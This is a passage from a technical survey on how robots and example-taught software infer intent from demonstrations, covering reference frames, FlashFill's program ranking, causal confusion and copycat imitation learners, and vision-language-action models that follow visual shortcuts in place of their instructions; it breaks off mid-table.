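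Guiding an arm by hand is easier than using a pendant, but it gives the robot no more information about the task. As Alexandrova, Cakmak and colleagues note in *Robot Programming by Demonstration with Interactive Action Visualizations*, the hand-guiding interfaces on many industrial robots produce a fixed sequence of joint angles, which can't generalise. Often it doesn't need to, because clamps, trays and stops, which engineers call *fixtures*, prevent distribution shift by holding every part in the same place each time. While the fixtures hold, nobody can tell, or needs to know, whether a stored position stands for a point in space or for the part at that point.

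### A tray that moves

Suppose a technician guides a gripper to a part in a tray. The pick point is at (400, 200), measured in millimetres from the robot's base, and the tray's nearest corner is at (350, 150), so the part is 50 mm from the corner along each axis. Someone later slides the tray 70 mm, moving that corner to (420, 150) and the part to (470, 200). The gripper goes to the part's new position if the program stored the pick point relative to the tray. If the program stored it relative to the robot, the gripper returns to (400, 200) and closes on nothing, 20 mm outside the tray.

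These two programs differ only in their *reference frames*, the coordinate systems they use to specify positions. A third program might follow the tray's corner but not its rotation. The table shows where each program would send the gripper. In the last column, the tray has also made a quarter turn anticlockwise about its corner.

| Program | Tray unmoved | Tray slid | Tray slid and turned |
|---|---|---|---|
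| Ignores the tray | (400, 200) | (400, 200) | (400, 200) |
| Follows the tray's position only | (400, 200) | (470, 200) | (470, 200) |
| Follows its position and rotation | (400, 200) | (470, 200) | (370, 200) |

All three programs fit the demonstration exactly. Repeating it with the tray unmoved teaches the robot nothing about the frame, because all three still output (400, 200). One demonstration with the tray at (420, 150) would rule out the first program. Distinguishing between the other two would require a demonstration with the tray turned.

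Real workbenches hold other objects besides the tray. If the robot can detect three objects, each stored position might be defined relative to any of them or to the robot's base. That gives four readings per position, and 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 readings of a program with ten positions. Always choosing the tray wouldn't work, because if the technician guides the part to a machine bolted to the floor, the drop-off point should stay put when the tray moves.

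Industrial controllers commonly leave the choice of reference frame to the technician. To teach a pick from a tray, the technician touches three points on the tray with the tool to define a frame, then attaches the pick point to it. If the tray moves, a person or camera measures the frame again, and every attached position moves with it. The controller does not infer intent. Other commercial tools, such as Franka Desk, have the user assemble a task from ready-made skills and fill in their settings, which limits in advance what each step can mean. Alexandrova and colleagues describe how people could guide the arm of Baxter, a robot from Rethink Robotics, through overhead pick-and-place movements, which the robot then tied to the objects it perceived. The object is usually the right frame for that narrow kind of task.

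These designs suggest that manufacturers would rather give the technician an extra step than have a heavy arm act on a wrong guess. The designs don't show how often a guess would be wrong, and companies publish few figures on how often taught programs fail in factories. Most of the available figures come from research prototypes.

### Research robots that generalise from a few demonstrations

In the early 1980s, researchers began trying to make factory robots do more than replay demonstrations. *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) describes systems that recorded the gripper's position, the forces on the object, and the positions of the obstacles and the target. The systems divided this recording into subgoals and described them with rules that used terms such as "in contact" and "close-to". Designers had to specify in advance how near counted as close,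 so they decided part of how a demonstration would be interpreted before anyone gave one.

Later systems got the missing information from different sources. NODDY, which Andreae presented in 1984, merged several demonstrations into one general program. The system in *Robot Programming by Demonstration (RPD)* (Friedrich, Münch and colleagues, 1996) needed only one demonstration because it also took the user's intentions as input. Klingspor, Demiris and Kaiser (1997) list both in their survey *Human-Robot-Communication and Machine Learning*. Billard and colleagues outline a dialogue in which the robot can build a model of the skill from the demonstration, check whether the new situation leaves the model ambiguous, and query the user if it does. In the tray example, the answer "the part goes with the tray" would resolve an ambiguity that would remain however many times the user repeated the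 same demonstration.

Dillmann's group in Karlsruhe, where Friedrich worked, had another reason not to rely on the recording alone. In *Teaching and understanding intelligent service robots*, Dillmann, Kaiser and colleagues (1995) warn that a human teacher can't be expected to demonstrate an optimal solution, so the robot has to adapt what it sees. Their approach turns a demonstration into a sequence of skills the robot already has, such as approaching a door, going through it and docking. This shortens the list of possible intents, much as the restriction to simple descriptions did in the green-ball room. It also has the same drawback, because the robot can't learn a task that needs a skill outside its set. In later work, Pardowitz, Knoop and Dillmann combined demonstrations of laying a table with the user's spoken comments.

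In *One-shot Robot Programming by Demonstration by Adapting Motion Segments*, Groth and Henrich tried to teach a robot from one demonstration with no comments. At the University of Bayreuth, they guided a Kuka arm through a task by hand while an overhead camera located the objects. They acknowledge that a method with less information needs more assumptions. They assume that useful work mostly involves objects, and that each point on the path belongs to a single coordinate frame, that of the nearest object within a cut-off distance. Points far from any object count as travel between one object and the next. In a new scene, the stretches of path near an object move and turn with it, while the travel stretches lengthen or shorten to connect them.

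The cut-off is twice the diameter of the largest object or half the distance between the two closest frames, whichever is smaller. We can apply this rule to the tray, taking its corner as the origin of its frame and assuming the camera detects trays and tools but not the small part. The pick point is 71 mm from the corner. With nothing else nearby, the rule defines the pick point relative to the tray, as the technician wants.

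If somebody has left a screwdriver in the tray, centred at (430, 200), its centre is 94 mm from the tray's corner, so the cut-off shrinks to 47 mm. The tray is now too far from the pick point to count, but the screwdriver, 30 mm away, is near enough. The program will send the gripper to a spot beside the screwdriver, wherever the screwdriver is, and the robot can't complete the task if someone has put it back in the toolbox. Groth and Henrich allow for other measures of distance, including ones based on timing or social cues, which might avoid this mistake.

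Their main test used 140 recorded demonstrations of two tasks, grasping an object and moving an object. They adapted each demonstration to the object positions in every demonstration of the same task, including itself, and compared the computed path with the one the person had taken, for a total of 10,000 comparisons. When the two scenes were arranged differently, the average correlation between the paths was at least 0.81 for grasping but fell as low as 0.51 for moving an object, the longer task. These correlations measure how much the robot's path resembles a person's, not how often the robot succeeds, since a path can have a similar shape and still miss the part by a few centimetres.

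When the scene was unchanged from the demonstration, the match was perfect because the method replays the recording. Groth and Henrich required this because they considered the demonstration the ground truth about what the user wants. Exact replay also means that a user who tests a program without moving anything will never discover a wrong frame. Their second method, in *One-Shot Robot Programming by Demonstration using an Online Oriented Particles Simulation*, has the same property. It treats the path as a chain of particles that nearby objects pull along and obstacles push aside, and it also uses distance to decide which objects matter.

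### What happened when novices did the teaching

Alexandrova and colleagues tested a similar nearest-object rule with people who had never used the system. The user moved the arms of a PR2, a two-armed research robot, and used voice commands to save positions, called *keyframes*. The software linked each keyframe to the nearest object, or to the robot's base if no object was close enough. A screen showed these links as arrows, and the user could change them with a mouse.

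Ten people aged 19 to 26, recruited on a university campus, each taught the robot three tasks: putting a sponge in a fixed spot, picking up a plate with two hands and putting it down, and dropping three building blocks into a box. They could work on each task until they were satisfied, and all ten got all three tasks working. One of the researchers later ran every program in five new arrangements of the objects.

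| Task | Successful runs by novices' programs | Successful runs by an expert's program |
|---|---|---|
| Sponge | 40 of 50 | 4 of 5 |
| Plate | 28 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
| Blocks | 39 of 50 | 4 of 5 |

The novices' programs failed in 43 of 150 runs, or 29%. The most common reason they generalised poorly was a mistaken link to an object. For example, in the reverse of the tray problem, two participants saved a put-down position that the software linked to where the plate started, although the plate was meant to end up in a fixed place. Both programs worked in the arrangement the participants had tried, but each worked in only one of the five new ones. A few clicks would have fixed the error, but the participants probably didn't know it was there.

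The 29% also reflects poor object detection and the difficulty of coordinating two arms. Alexandrova and colleagues don't give a count for each cause, so the figure doesn't measure how often intent was misread. They also hadn't told participants that the programs would have to work with new arrangements. Participants who knew this might have moved the plate and tried again.

Knowing how the robot chooses a frame seems to help a great deal. When the researchers programmed twelve tasks themselves, 50 of 60 test runs succeeded, and all ten failures came from errors in locating an object. Alexandrova and colleagues suggest that the display gave some novices this knowledge too. A participant who wanted a fixed position could move the gripper well away from everything on the table before saving the position. Such participants were adjusting their demonstrations of the task to suit the rule the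 robot would use to interpret them.

Keyframes also discard the route between saved positions, which is fine if the route didn't matter. In a master's thesis, Knaust had inexperienced users program a robot both by single points and by whole recorded movements. They used the recorded movements successfully, but their point-to-point programs often made the robot collide with its surroundings. Presumably the users had steered around obstacles without saving a point there, so the programs left out a detour that mattered.

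Other projects have added ways for users to state what a recording leaves out. Riedl, Orendt and Henrich extended playback programming with loops and branches that depend on sensor readings, and tested the system with users. In *Intuitive Knowledge Representations for Interactive Robot Programming* (2021), Liebl writes that shop-floor workers may lose track of what a system has learned as tasks become more complex, and that they need ways to set constraints that no algorithm can extract from the demonstration. Neural policies learn features from the camera images in many recordings, so a worker has no list of frames to inspect.

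### Macros that guess

A problem similar to the tray problem occurs in office software. If a user makes the third line of a document bold, a macro recorder can store "the third line", but the user may have meant the line that begins with a name, or every line in capitals. The report *Programming by Example* (1991) treats robots and office programs as one problem. It draws on four prototype learners, for technical drawing, text editing, office tasks and robot assembly, and concludes that such learners need some way to focus attention so that the search for generalisations stays manageable.

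*Human-Agent Interaction and Machine Learning*, by Kaiser, Klingspor and Friedrich, mentions several other desktop learners from those years. Lieberman's MONDRIAN learned graphical editing procedures, and a program by Hermens and Schlimmer helped complete repetitive forms. Maulsby's agents learned text formatting by watching the user and accepted corrections while carrying out the task. McDaniel let users give hints by selecting the important data at key moments, including data that the screen normally hides. McDaniel writes that machine learning can be unreliable and mysterious to an untrained user.

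*Why PBD Systems Fail* (Lau, 2008) reports that programming by demonstration (PBD) had not yet been widely adopted. Lau draws on three systems from her own research. The first, SMARTedit, learned repetitive text edits. It started with all the editing programs consistent with the user's first example and removed those that didn't fit later ones, much like the elimination in the green-ball room. Elimination treats mistakes in the examples as evidence, so a single mistake can permanently remove the right program. If the user made one, or wanted an edit that SMARTedit's language couldn't express, no program survived. SMARTedit then made no predictions, and the user had to start again.

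Sheepdog, Lau's second system, learned technical-support procedures, such as repairing a laptop's network settings, from recordings of experts. Early versions treated everything a user did as part of the task, as behavioural cloning does, and failed if an ordinary interruption, such as an instant message, popped up halfway through. Users could find out what a learned procedure would do only by running it. The system administrators Sheepdog was meant for worried that a procedure might accidentally wipe a client's hard disk. Lau points out that 99% accuracy may not satisfy anyone if the remaining 1% can be destructive.

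The third system, CoScripter, recorded web tasks as a list of steps in plain language, which users could read and edit. This helped people trust it, but when it misinterpreted one step, the rest of the script usually went wrong too. CoScripter would then report that it had finished successfully, and few users watched closely enough to notice that it hadn't.

Lau's evidence comes from user studies and informal feedback, without failure rates, and not all of it concerns misread intent. People avoided SMARTedit partly because it was a separate text editor, and some CoScripter users complained that finding the right script took longer than doing the job by hand. The complaints do establish that users will tolerate little demonstration. They rarely give more than a handful of examples, and they want to correct a wrong rule directly ("set the font size to 12") rather than demonstrate again.

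### How FlashFill ranks its guesses

Microsoft brought software taught by example to a mass market with FlashFill in Excel 2013, which completes a spreadsheet column after the user types one or more of the results. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the underlying algorithm, which searches for programs in a small text-processing language and ranks those that fit the examples.

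Ranking is necessary because so many programs fit the same example. In *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, Singh and Gulwani describe a user with a column of first names who types "Mr. Roger" beside "Roger". The user obviously wants to put "Mr." in front of each name, but the "r" in "Mr." could also be copied from a letter in "Roger". FlashFill finds more than 1,000 expressions that would extract that "r" and more than 10,000 that would extract the name, which combine into more than 10 million programs that fit this one example. A program that takes the "r" from the first letter of the name would turn the next entry, "Simon", into "Ms. Simon".

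A rule that treats short pieces of text as constants would fix this, but it fails for another user, who types "M.Sipser" beside "Mark Sipser". If the "M" is a constant, the program turns "Louis Johnson" into "M.Johnson". Singh and Gulwani conclude that simple features such as size aren't enough to identify the right program.

They score each program on many features and learn the weights from tasks whose right answers they know. For the "r" in "Mr.", the features include its length, its share of the whole output, and whether its neighbours are constants. For the "M" in "M.Sipser", the relevant features are that the letter is a capital and that people often want the first capital letter of a name. Training adjusts the weights until some correct program outranks all the incorrect ones. Any correct program will do, since all of them fill the column correctly.

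Singh and Gulwani tested a learned ranking of programs on more than 175 tasks from the Excel team and help forums. It needed 1.48 examples per task on average, compared with 4.17 for an earlier hand-made ranking that favoured simple programs, and one example was enough for 74% of the tasks. The improvement comes from a better prior, based on what other people have wanted from similar columns, rather than from more information in the user's example. It should therefore help most with common requests and least with unusual ones.

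In the remaining 26% of tasks, the first guess was wrong somewhere and the user had to notice, which can be hard. Singh and Gulwani give the example of a user who wants the cities from a column of addresses and types "Cambridge" for the first, "243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145". One program that fits takes the third run of letters in each address. In their four-row example, this gets Cambridge and Seattle right, though Seattle only because the "th" in "128th St" counts as a run of letters. But it shortens Los Angeles to "Los" and San Mateo to "San". In a column of 5,000 addresses, a user who glances at the first screen could easily miss such errors.

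*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, by Mayer, Soares and colleagues, quotes a warning from John Walkenbach, who wrote well-known Excel textbooks. He called FlashFill a great concept that could lead to "lots of bad data", because most of the results will be fine and people may not notice the exceptions. Showing users the inferred program doesn't necessarily help. When experts complained that they couldn't see how a related Microsoft tool for extracting data from text files worked, the company added an option to display its top-ranked program. One of them responded, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

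Mayer and colleagues built two alternatives. One paraphrases the top program in English and lets the user swap parts of it for other highly ranked choices. The other runs the competing programs on the user's own data and asks the user about entries where the outputs differ. In user studies on extracting data from text files, each version significantly reduced errors without changing the time people took. Participants slightly preferred the version that asked questions, which surprised Mayer and colleagues because earlier users had wanted to see the programs.

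FlashFill can guess more safely than a robot because its output appears at once in a column that the user can inspect and undo. A robot that guesses the wrong frame may hit something before anyone can correct it. But the published figures don't show how many wrong cells people leave in their own spreadsheets, which are the errors that worried Walkenbach. Singh and Gulwani count how many examples a task needs, which matters only if the user spots the wrong rows, and the participants in Mayer and colleagues' studies were working on set tasks.

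## Experiments that plant a misleading cue in robot training

People who use taught robots and programs seldom find out which features of a demonstration the learner relied on, so field experience can't show how often learners copy the wrong ones. Researchers can find out by planting an incidental feature and always pairing it with the right action during training, so that responding to the feature and doing what the teacher intended fit the demonstrations equally well. They then break the pairing in a *crossed test* to see which of the two the learner follows. In the green-ball room, a researcher could train the robot only on green balls and then offer it a red ball and a green cube. The robot has learned the shape if it takes the ball, and the colour if it takes the cube.

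The usual check on a trained policy would not reveal the difference. Engineers normally hold back some of the demonstrations and measure how well the policy predicts the teacher's actions in them. The planted pairing holds in those demonstrations too, so a policy that relies on the cue gets a good score.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reports the best-known experiments of this kind and introduces the problem with an imagined car. A network learns to drive from images recorded behind the wheel while a person drives. The images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the driver's braking almost perfectly from the light, so training does little to make it respond to pedestrians. When the network drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, but it brakes only when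 the light is on. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, has to use what is in front of the car, and it drives well.

De Haan and colleagues call this *causal confusion*, in which the learner mistakes something correlated with the expert's actions for the cause of those actions. The final version of the paper renames it "causal misidentification", but the older name remains in use. A telltale sign is that the learner performs worse when given more information.

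Their experiments replace the brake light with a record of the expert's previous action. They used MountainCar (in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs that had already mastered each task. In MountainCar and Hopper, the learner received the previous action as an extra input, and a comparison learner received random noise in its place. In the Atari games, a small number in the corner of the screen encoded the previous action, and the comparison learner saw the ordinary screen. Both learners had identical networks and the same demonstrations.

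All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations with almost no error, but the learners that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the others, or never caught up. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an early version of the paper by de Haan and colleagues reports scores of 15.0 on the ordinary screen and −4.0 with the number added, although the learner that saw the number predicted held-out data better.

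In the demonstrations, the number helps predict the expert's next action because experts tend to repeat an action over several frames. Once the learner is playing, the number shows the learner's own last action instead of the expert's. If that action was a mistake, following the number means repeating it.

De Haan and colleagues found the same symptom in an experiment without a planted cue. Wang and co-authors had trained policies to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with and without access to the car's past positions.

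| Policy input | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. An engineer who chose between these policies by their held-out scores would pick the one that crashed almost twice as often. De Haan and colleagues call the result strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. This evidence is weaker than their own experiments in one respect. History contains many things besides past actions, and Wang and co-authors didn't isolate which one was responsible. The collision counts also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55.

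### Choosing among the possible causes

If the learner knew which inputs the expert had responded to, it could ignore the rest. De Haan and colleagues propose a way to find out:

1. Describe each observation with n separate variables. For Pong, a second network compresses each screen into 30 numbers.
2. Treat every subset of the variables as a candidate set of causes. There are 2ⁿ subsets, or 1,073,741,824 for 30 variables.
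3. Train one policy to cover all of them. At each training step, the computer picks a subset at random, blanks out the other variables, and tells the network which ones it kept. The network learns to predict the expert's action from whatever remains.
4. Collect new evidence about which subset is right, from the expert or from trial runs.
5. Use that evidence to estimate one weight for each variable, on the assumption that the variables contribute separately. This requires 30 weights instead of a billion scores. Keep the subset with the best total.

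In the expert-query version of step 4, the computer runs the mixture of policies, finds the situations where the candidate subsets disagree most, and asks the expert for the right action in each one. A subset scores well if it predicts the expert's answers. In the trial-run version, the computer plays whole episodes with one subset at a time and records the total reward for each episode.

On MountainCar and Hopper, a few dozen trial runs recovered most of the lost performance, and the chosen subsets contained the true causes and left out the planted cue. Querying an expert also helped, and took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. The table gives the Atari scores that de Haan and colleagues reported in the early version, after 1,000 trial runs.

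| Policy using compressed screens | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted number | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Planted number | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| Planted number, causes chosen by trial runs | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |
| Planted number, inputs randomly dropped in training | −8.3 | 28.2 | 40.4 |

Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect measure of playing well. The method also depends on having variables that each describe one thing, which a camera image doesn't provide. When they mixed MountainCar's three variables by a fixed rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 after trial runs and from −140 to −165 after expert queries.

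Both versions add information that the demonstrations lack. The trial runs need someone to score each episode, which means stating the goal as a number, and engineers often use demonstrations to avoid doing that. The method also searches for what caused the expert's actions, which is not always what the expert wanted. If a teacher always starts wiping at the window end, the teacher is responding to the window, so even a perfect search for causes would keep the window as a cue.

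Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, need neither the queries nor the rewards. They start each demonstration from a randomly chosen state. Their algorithm then hides an input from the learner if no part of that starting state is statistically linked both to the input and to what the expert does soon afterwards. For example, it would hide a dashboard light that doesn't depend on the starting state. They prove that the procedure never hides an input the expert used, assuming, among other things, that irrelevant inputs don't mislead the expert. The researcher must also be able to set the starting state. They demonstrated the method on two simple simulated systems.

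### Learners that repeat the last action

De Haan and colleagues planted the previous action as a cue, but a policy can often infer that action without anyone planting it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who brakes at a red light and accelerates after it turns green. If a recording of this has 100 moments, repeating the previous action gives the right answer at 98 of the 99 moments that have a predecessor, yet a car that follows this rule will never leave the light. Wen and colleagues call such a policy a *copycat*, and expect copycats wherever the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can work out past actions from past observations, such as two successive video frames.

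Past observations are useful because a single frame doesn't show how fast other cars are moving. Wen and colleagues tested how learners use them by training policies, called clones, to imitate experts on six simulated robots. The clones received two successive readings of the joint positions but no velocities. The researchers measured how well another network could predict each expert's and clone's next action from its last nine actions alone. The clones were more predictable than their experts on all six robots. On Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. Some clones controlling HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, never started moving, and a walking robot fell because it kept its right knee extended.

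In these experiments, the clones that used a history of two readings beat the clones that used one on five of the six robots, though they remained far below the experts. This improvement doesn't rule out a copying problem. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) stresses that copying past actions can hold a policy back even where history helps, and that learners recover those actions from camera images when they aren't given them directly.

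Wen and colleagues' remedy splits the policy into a part that summarises the observations and a part that chooses an action from the summary. A second network is trained to predict the previous action from the summary, while the summarising part is trained to make that prediction fail. Removing all information about the previous action would discard useful information, because the right next action is often the same one. They therefore also give the second network the next action, so the summary improves its prediction only if it contains information about the past that the next action doesn't. They also add a penalty that keeps the summary short.

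With both measures, the average reward on Hopper rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. With the rival network alone, the policy's reward more than doubled, to 683, even though its error in predicting the expert's held-out demonstrations grew about tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0095.

DAgger, with 1,000 expert queries, did better than this remedy on most of the robots. It has an advantage here because a copycat's own mistakes lead it into situations where copying fails. When the robot has just done the wrong thing, the expert's correction gives it an example in which the right action differs from the last one.

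Wen and colleagues' method brought no significant improvement with image inputs. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, later reported success with images in a driving simulator and on simulated robots. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) still addresses the problem and lists other remedies, such as hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

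*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) groups copycats with policies that follow distracting objects or camera angles, and says each problem has needed its own fix, apart from the expensive option of querying an expert online. It also mentions a rival explanation, that the failures come from distribution shift caused by feedback from the learner's own actions, not from mistaken causes. The two explanations are hard to separate for copycats, because the cue misleads only once the learner's actions replace the expert's. A camera angle is a clearer test, since the robot's actions don't affect it.

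### Why ignoring the instruction costs so little in training

A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy built on a pretrained image-and-text model. It takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements. The teacher can state the intent in the instruction, such as "pick up any cloth", but this only helps with underdetermination if the model learns from the demonstrations that instructions matter. The demonstrations may not contain much evidence of that.

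Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, put a number on this. Write v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action, and let H(a|v) be the average uncertainty about the action for somebody who has seen only the image. If training maximises the probability of the demonstrated actions, the lowest average loss a policy can reach is H(a|v) without the instruction and H(a|v,ℓ) with it. The difference is what the instruction is worth:

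H(a|v) − H(a|v,ℓ) = H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|v,a) ≤ H(ℓ|v)

The equality holds because, given the image, the instruction provides exactly as much information about the action as the action does about the instruction. That amount can't exceed H(ℓ|v), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. So if H(ℓ|v) is at most ε, the best vision-only policy loses at most ε.

Suppose a robot's training data show the same kitchen in every recording. The instruction is to put the bowl on the stove in 99% of them and in the drawer in 1%. The uncertainty about the instruction, given the scene, is −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01, or about 0.056 nats. If the two instructions were equally common, it would be 0.69. Ignoring the instruction therefore raises a policy's average loss by at most 0.056, but the policy will put the bowl on the stove almost every time somebody asks for the drawer.

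In robot data, ε is small because each recording contains hundreds of images but only one instruction, and operators usually repeat one task many times in one scene. If each scene appears with only one task, ε is zero, and nothing in the demonstrations requires the robot to use the instruction.

They give no reason to ignore it either. Xu and colleagues conclude that training will end in the vision-only policy because that policy is simpler, but the inequality doesn't establish which solution a network will learn. The inequality also applies only to the best possible policy under one kind of loss, and many current models minimise another.

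In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a policy performs without instructions. They trained one model normally and another on images alone, using LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Each scene has a single task in three of LIBERO's four groups, but several tasks share a scene in the fourth, called Goal.

| LIBERO group | Success with instructions | Success with images alone |
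|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

On 24 tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, the figures were 47.8% with instructions and 44.6% without. A robot can therefore score well on such benchmarks while ignoring its instructions entirely.

Ordinary models don't necessarily ignore their instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models that had been trained with instructions, but deleted the instructions at test time. Average success on the LIBERO benchmark fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. All three models had therefore been making some use of the instructions, and π0 had relied on them heavily.

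### The same demonstrations, different models

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, used camera viewpoint as a misleading cue to test what a model does when the image and the instruction conflict. They trained policies in LIBERO on two groups of demonstrations, each with its own object positions, instructions and range of viewpoints, and then swapped the viewpoints. On a physical robot, they gave π0 one task's instruction from the other task's viewpoint, and it carried out the task associated with that viewpoint.

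*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, October 2026) applied this test to a wider range of models. T is the task named in the instruction, and Z is the irrelevant visual cue. Training contains only the pairs (T_A, Z_A) and (T_B, Z_B), and the crossed test uses (T_A, Z_B) and (T_B, Z_A). The paper reports how often the robot completes the instructed task, and a *shortcut rate*, the percentage of crossed trials in which it attempts the task that matches the cue. In the LIBERO version, both tasks involve picking up a bowl, and a trial counts as a shortcut if the gripper is nearer the wrong bowl when it first closes. A trial can be neither a success nor a shortcut, for example if the robot fumbles the right bowl.

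They repeated the experiment in a second simulator, where a block had to go on a mat to the left or the right. In training, one task always had a brown background and the other a white one. These are the crossed results, averaged over three training runs, with the widest gap between camera angles:

| Model | Camera: correct task | Camera: shortcut | Background: correct task | Background: shortcut |
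|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, action part untrained at the start | 4% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA, older image-and-text model | 4% | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 0% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Two policies trained on identical demonstrations can thus have shortcut rates of 0% and 100%. SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 and π0.5, so size doesn't explain the difference. General ability doesn't explain it either. Gerigk and colleagues built a version of SmolVLA around Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average benchmark results of the image-and-text models they tried. That version had a high shortcut rate and little success. The version with the highest shortcut rate used PaliGemma, the image-and-text model inside π0.

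SmolVLA's shortcut rates of zero show only that it avoided the wrong task. It also failed at least 90% of the crossed trials, and even with the familiar camera pairings it succeeded in only 62% of trials. An unfamiliar combination of view and instruction seems to disrupt its movements in some other way, which a shortcut rate doesn't measure.

Gerigk and colleagues also looked inside the networks. They recorded the internal activity from which each model computes its movements, and averaged it for each of the two training pairs. For a crossed case with activity h, they call the average for the training pair with the same task c_task, and the average for the pair with the same cue c_cue. The *action margin* is then

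m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

where the double bars mean distance. A positive value means that the activity is closer to what the cue calls for. Across 21 combinations of model and camera gap, the action margin ranked the cases in much the same order as the shortcut rate (a rank correlation of 0.83), without anyone running the robot.

They traced how the cue takes effect by blocking one source of information at a time. In all three models they analysed, the image shifts the activity in the early layers towards the cue. In SmolVLA, later layers use the instruction to shift it back. In the models with high shortcut rates, this correction is weak or even in the wrong direction.

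### Task scrubbing

Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, *task scrubbing*, resembles Wen and colleagues' rival network. During training, a small classifier learns to identify the task from the processed image, while the part of the model that processes images learns to make this difficult. The instruction still identifies the task, so training encourages the rest of the model to use it.

When the planted cue was the camera angle, scrubbing reduced π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its crossed success from 0% to 48%, while success on the familiar pairings stayed at about 70%. SmolVLA's crossed success rose from 10% to 73%. π0.5 improved in only two of three training runs, and its average success on familiar pairings fell from 66% to 45%. In the third run, its shortcut rate was still about 90%. In the background test, scrubbing eliminated shortcuts in the SmolVLA version with the untrained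 action part but cut its success on familiar pairings from 95% to 50%.

They also tested two models on a physical two-armed robot that had to put a cup on the left or the right. When the cup's colour was the only visual cue that indicated the task, shortcut rates were 0% for SmolVLA and 17.5% for the version with the older image-and-text model. When a blue towel in the background also indicated the task, the rates rose to 27.5% and 100%. Scrubbing removed every shortcut in the towel condition, and both models then succeeded in more than 90% of crossed trials. Each condition had only one training run.

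Surprisingly, scrubbing does not remove the cue. A simple classifier trained afterwards can still identify the task from the processed image. Gerigk and colleagues think the contest keeps changing how the model encodes the task visually, so the instruction is a more stable guide while the policy is learning. Penalising attention to the image worked less well, leaving shortcut rates of 68% for π0 and 79% for π0.5.

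The remedy has drawbacks that matter outside the laboratory. Each training example needs a task label, and someone has to set the scrubbing strength for each model and setting. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength partly by looking at crossed results, which an engineer who doesn't know the misleading cue can't do. They say that choosing it reliably from the ordinary pairings alone remains an open problem. Scrubbing also assumes that the instruction should decide the task, but nothing in the demonstrations supports that assumption over the alternative.

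Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, make a different assumption explicit by altering viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds in recorded trajectories and training a model to treat the altered versions as the same task. On the swapped-camera test, their basic model never completed the instructed task and scored 0.73 for following the cue. The full method scored 0.58 for success and 0.05 for following the cue. Because the designers chose which changes should not matter, the method should help mainly with cues similar to the changes they chose.

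### New instructions in familiar scenes

Several tests from 2026 use the pairings of scenes and instructions already in ordinary benchmarks, rather than planting a cue. They give the robot a new instruction in a scene it knows. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 such tasks for LIBERO layouts, all possible in their scenes. Some, for example, ask for an object that had only been part of the background. The table shows average success at the new task and how often the robot completed the old one instead.

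| Model | Completed the instructed task | Completed the training task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The second column matters because a robot could fail a new task simply for lack of skill, but these robots often carried out a different task competently. When Fang and colleagues removed the old target from some of the scenes, average success at the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%. Their remedy is to run the model with and without the instruction and exaggerate the difference between the two outputs. The stronger version, which uses a separately trained vision-only model for comparison, raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 21.7%, so most attempts still failed.

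A policy can also respond to the words of an instruction without following their meaning. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a coffee-making task with one object above another. The researchers recombined two layouts with two ways of naming the target, by position ("top" or "bottom") and by colour ("red" or "blue"), so that a robot choosing at random would be right half the time.

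| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
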